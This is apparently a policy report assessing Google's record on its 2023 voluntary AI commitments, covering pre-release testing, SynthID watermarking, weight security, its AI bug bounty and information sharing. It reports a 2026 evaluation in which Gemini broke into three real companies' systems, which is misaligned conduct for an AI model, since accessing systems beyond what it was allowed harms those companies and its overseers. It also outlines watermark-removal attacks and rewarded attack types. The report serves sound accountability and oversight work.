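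Whether a model needs the full assessment therefore depends on whether it counts as new. In its 2025 card, Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series", and it later described Gemini 3.1 Pro in similar terms as part of the Gemini 3 series. If Google treats such a model as a later version, it can decide for itself to skip the full assessment. Some exception for updates is reasonable, because retesting every small one would be wasteful, but the red-teaming pledge applies to "all major public releases" and makes no exception for later versions. Other companies can test the version they release in at least some cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version.

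Crossing an alert threshold does not automatically stop a release. Google first studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding protections. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold. Google may also conclude that releasing its model adds little risk of misuse if rivals' similar models are already available with few protections.

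The framework is narrower than the 2023 pledge in two other ways. Bias is left to Google's other policies, and self-replication is not one of the framework's risk areas. Outside testing is also optional. Under the framework, Google "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" where appropriate, whereas in 2023 it promised external red-teaming for every major release. Google seems to have gone beyond the framework with Argon, since the Argon report covers outside testing in three risk areas, but the framework does not require it to do the same for future models.

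### What access have government institutes had?

The UK institute had tested earlier generations of Gemini before 2025, according to Nolan and Kahn. It had to wait until after the release to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. That made the testing much less useful, because the public would already be exposed to any serious problem before the institute could ask Google to fix it or delay the launch.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the AI Security Institute on 11 December 2025. The work includes simulating real tasks to study AI's economic effects. The institute describes the agreement as "a new research MOU", or memorandum of understanding. Research cooperation may well give the institute's staff a closer look at Google's models, but it is not a promise to hand over each new model before launch.

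It is not established whether the institute tested Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 4 before their public release. Early access has become less certain across the industry. Kelly (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from those two companies. This does not show what Google chose, but a refusal by Google would no longer look unusual.

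There is less evidence about the American institute. As of December 2024, Wang and colleagues had found no lasting agreement between it and Google. In April 2025, Google did not tell Fortune whether the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google listed outside testers for TIME that August, the only government body it named was the British institute.

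## Did Google keep its promises on watermarking, security and information sharing?

Google has made more demonstrable progress on watermarking, the subject of the fifth commitment, than on testing. In the White House text, companies promise robust marks and a way to check for them. Each mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. The commitment doesn't cover content that people can easily tell from reality, or systems that a company introduced before it had a watermark.

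### How SynthID works

Google released its watermark, SynthID, in August 2023 as a beta for cloud customers who generated images with its Imagen model. SynthID marks an image after the model generates it, so it can work with any image model. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder makes small changes to an image's pixels, and the decoder scores how likely any image is to carry the mark.

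Training minimises the decoder's expected errors on images that have been randomly edited, such as by cropping or compression, both with and without the mark. It also keeps the visible difference between each original image and the encoder's marked version below a fixed limit. The decoder therefore learns to find the mark after ordinary edits, while the mark stays invisible. For sound, Google DeepMind turns the audio into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), marks that, and turns it back. The mark can also carry a short code that Google can use to record which model made the content.

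Watermark detection is probabilistic because an unmarked image can resemble a marked one by chance, and editing can weaken or remove a real mark. Google has to choose a score above which it treats an image as marked. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more marked images.

Suppose a detector finds 99.98% of marked images and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. In a million images, 10,000 of them marked by Google, it would flag 9,998 of Google's images and 990 others. About one in eleven flagged images would be a false alarm, even though both error rates are small.

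Those are the rates Gowal and colleagues measured when they applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs. With every edit at the test's harshest setting, the detector found 99.72% of marked images, while the best rival system found 83.37%. The short code was more fragile. After the harshest combinations of edits, the decoder read only about 89% of its bits correctly, so a detector might recognise Google's mark but misread which model made the image. Google ran these tests itself, on a version it offers to partners rather than the one in its own products.

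Watermarks withstand ordinary edits better than deliberate attacks. Outside researchers have repeatedly shown that a determined person can remove invisible watermarks from images. A team at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that its attack removed SynthID from most of the images it tried, though Google disputed the result. An attacker might also forge the watermark on a real photograph to make people think the photograph is fake. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and say they focused on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

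The commitment doesn't define "robust". Surviving everyday edits seems a fair standard, since probably no current watermark could survive every expert attack. SynthID meets that standard, at least in Google's tests.

### Where Google uses SynthID, and who can check for it

Google extended SynthID to music from its Lyria model in late 2023 and to video from its Veo model in 2024. It also marks the spoken summaries that its NotebookLM research tool generates. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), any Google application that generates audiovisual content must include "a robust provenance solution like SynthID" before launch. Gowal and colleagues wrote that by October 2025 the system was marking all of Google's AI-generated imagery and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Google marks some AI-generated text as well, which the commitment doesn't require.

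Google was much slower to let people check for the mark. In October 2025, more than two years after the beta began, the verification service was still open only to trusted testers. The following month, Google let anyone upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. It added video in December. The commitment sets no deadline for such tools, but its stated aim is to help users understand what is AI-generated, and a detector open only to selected testers did little for most users.

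Google also belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. In November 2025 Google began adding these records to images from Nano Banana Pro, then its newest image model. The records can hold more detail than a watermark, but websites often strip them by accident and anyone can delete them on purpose. Watermarks and provenance records work best together, though the commitment requires only one.

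A SynthID detector detects only SynthID watermarks. If a rival's image generator does not use SynthID, its pictures get the same negative result as a real photograph. People could easily mistake "no mark found" for proof that an image is real. But this is a limit of the commitment, which covers only each company's own content.

Google kept the fifth commitment, but it took more than two years to give the general public a detector.

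### Has Google protected its model weights?

The third commitment covers staff access to unreleased model weights, insider threats and secure storage. Wang and colleagues found no public information about how Google protected Gemini's weights.

Google has since published a little more, in its answers to a questionnaire on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers (Google, 2025). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published the answers in April 2025. Asked how it protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", Google replied that it develops, trains and stores its frontier models within its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams. It didn't say which staff can access the weights or how it decides who can.

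Google was clearer about insider threats. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a programme to detect them, and wrote that it monitors its systems around the clock and has a team dedicated to insider threats and abuse. It did not say how the team works or what it has caught.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework also covers the theft of model weights. Version 2.0, from February 2025, rated security on a scale of 1 to 5 from the research organisation RAND, based on the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. For models that reach a critical level of ability in hacking or weapons, Google recommended security at about level 2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers. RAND expects protection against insiders only at level 3 and above, and Google reserved level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

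The 2023 commitment is stricter on insiders than the framework, because it requires a detection programme regardless of a model's capabilities. This difference doesn't mean Google broke the commitment, since the framework adds to the company's other security rules, and Google wrote in the questionnaire that it may protect a particular model more strongly than the framework specifies.

Outsiders can verify almost none of this. The Gemini app and Google Cloud are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but outsiders can't learn from the certificate who can copy the model weights. Google also wrote that its security reviews "can involve" outside experts, which is much weaker evidence than a published audit.

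### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, gives outsiders a rare look at how Google's defences worked in practice. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts each of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued until the spring of 2023, so the copying had stopped before Google made its promise in July.

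The stolen trade secrets concerned the chips, networking hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. The charges did not include the theft of model weights, so the case isn't direct evidence that Google broke its security commitment.

The Ding case is still relevant because the commitment requires insider-threat detection "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Ding stole trade secrets of this kind, and copied them for about a year without Google noticing. Google found the copies only at the end of 2023, more than five months after it promised a robust insider-threat detection programme.

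The indictment also contains evidence in Google's favour. It says Ding uploaded more files in early December 2023, after Google had made its promise, and that Google detected this and questioned him within about a week. This one case can't show whether Google had improved its monitoring by then or whether the uploads were easier to notice because Ding made them from China.

There is not enough public evidence to say whether Google kept the third commitment. Google says it has an insider-threat programme, but it has published too little about access to its model weights.

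### What does Google's bug bounty pay for?

The fourth commitment is easier to judge because a bug bounty has public rules. Google has run its main bounty programme since November 2010. In October 2023, three months after making the promise, it set out which attacks on generative AI it would pay people to report. In October 2025 it launched a separate bounty for AI products, with rewards of up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its main products. Bonuses for unusually good reports can raise that to $30,000.

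The 2025 rules mostly cover security flaws and related abuse. For example, Google pays for reports of attacks that make an AI assistant take harmful actions in someone else's account, leak private data, or reveal confidential details of a model. It doesn't pay for reports of jailbreaks that only get a model to produce forbidden content, or of false or biased answers. Google asks people to report those through the feedback button in the product because, it says, fixing them requires studying patterns across many reports.

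That reasoning is partly sensible. A company could receive thousands of slightly different prompts that all exploit one weakness, and it would be hard to decide which deserved a reward. But a feedback button gives a skilled researcher little reason to spend weeks looking for a serious failure, such as a reliable way to get help with a weapon. The commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses outsiders should be encouraged to report.

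Google has other ways of finding unsafe behaviour. In the questionnaire, it listed live hacking events, research grants and the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, a public contest to find prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. But six organisations created the contest as a shared resource for researchers, so it isn't a standing offer to reward people who find flaws in Google's own models.

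Even so, Google kept the fourth commitment as written, because adding its AI systems to its existing bug bounty was enough to meet it. The programme would serve the commitment's purpose better if it also paid for reports of serious jailbreaks.

### What has Google shared?

In the second commitment, Google promised only to "work toward" sharing information. The White House used firmer wording in its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which says the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". The weaker wording is the better guide to what Google promised, because it comes from the full text of the commitments, which the announcement only summarises.

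The commitment also required Google to join a safety forum, which it did by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum. By April 2025 it had signed an agreement with the other members to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. This goes beyond membership because it gives the companies an agreed way to pass on sensitive information. But Google's account of the agreement includes no example of a warning it sent or received.

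The Frontier Model Forum's public work is easier to see, and includes papers on safety practices, such as one on how companies should set the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Google also helped create the AI Safety Fund, which started with $10 million for independent research. Both are useful, but they are different from telling a rival or a government that a particular model has a dangerous ability.

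Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a new way round a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. The forum could still publish the number of warnings its members exchange, or describe old ones after companies have fixed the problem. The agreement is between companies, so it doesn't show what Google shares with governments, which the commitment also covers.

### The Gemini intrusions of 2026

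In May 2026, Gemini entered the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, was testing the model's hacking ability. The tests were supposed to involve only fictional companies, but one of these had the same name as a real company, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped once it identified the systems as real, and that the companies suffered no damage.

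Google learned of the intrusions about two months later. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google publicly confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

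Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew, but the published accounts do not give a date. It is unclear whether Google told any government, or whether it told its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum. Google has also not identified the companies or the version of Gemini, as TechSpot notes in *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google has since released that model to the public.

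The incident does not show that Google broke its promise on testing. The 2023 text requires companies to test models for hacking ability but does not mention keeping those tests away from real systems. The promise to store weights in a secure environment does not cover this either, because it concerns people stealing or releasing a model rather than what the model does during a test. If anything, the incident is evidence that Google was having outsiders test Gemini's hacking skills, as it had promised.

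The case matters more for the second commitment, on information sharing, which covers safety risks and dangerous capabilities whatever their cause. That plainly includes a model that breaks into real companies by mistake, even though Google told Xinhua that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment.

Google can fairly respond that the commitment covers sharing with companies and governments, not with the public. The other affected developers learned about the testing problem from Irregular, so they had less need to hear it from Google. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents of their own, so the general danger was already known.

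Its rivals' disclosures also count against Google, because they show that it could have gone public sooner. Governments were trying to work out how common such accidents were, and until September three of them were missing from the public record. If Google told officials privately in July or August, it did what the commitment asks. If it told only the three companies, it did very little to "work toward" sharing with governments in this case, though that phrase is too loose for this to be a clear breach.

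Google kept its promise to join a forum. Whether it has shared much about dangerous capabilities, with rivals or with governments, remains unproven.
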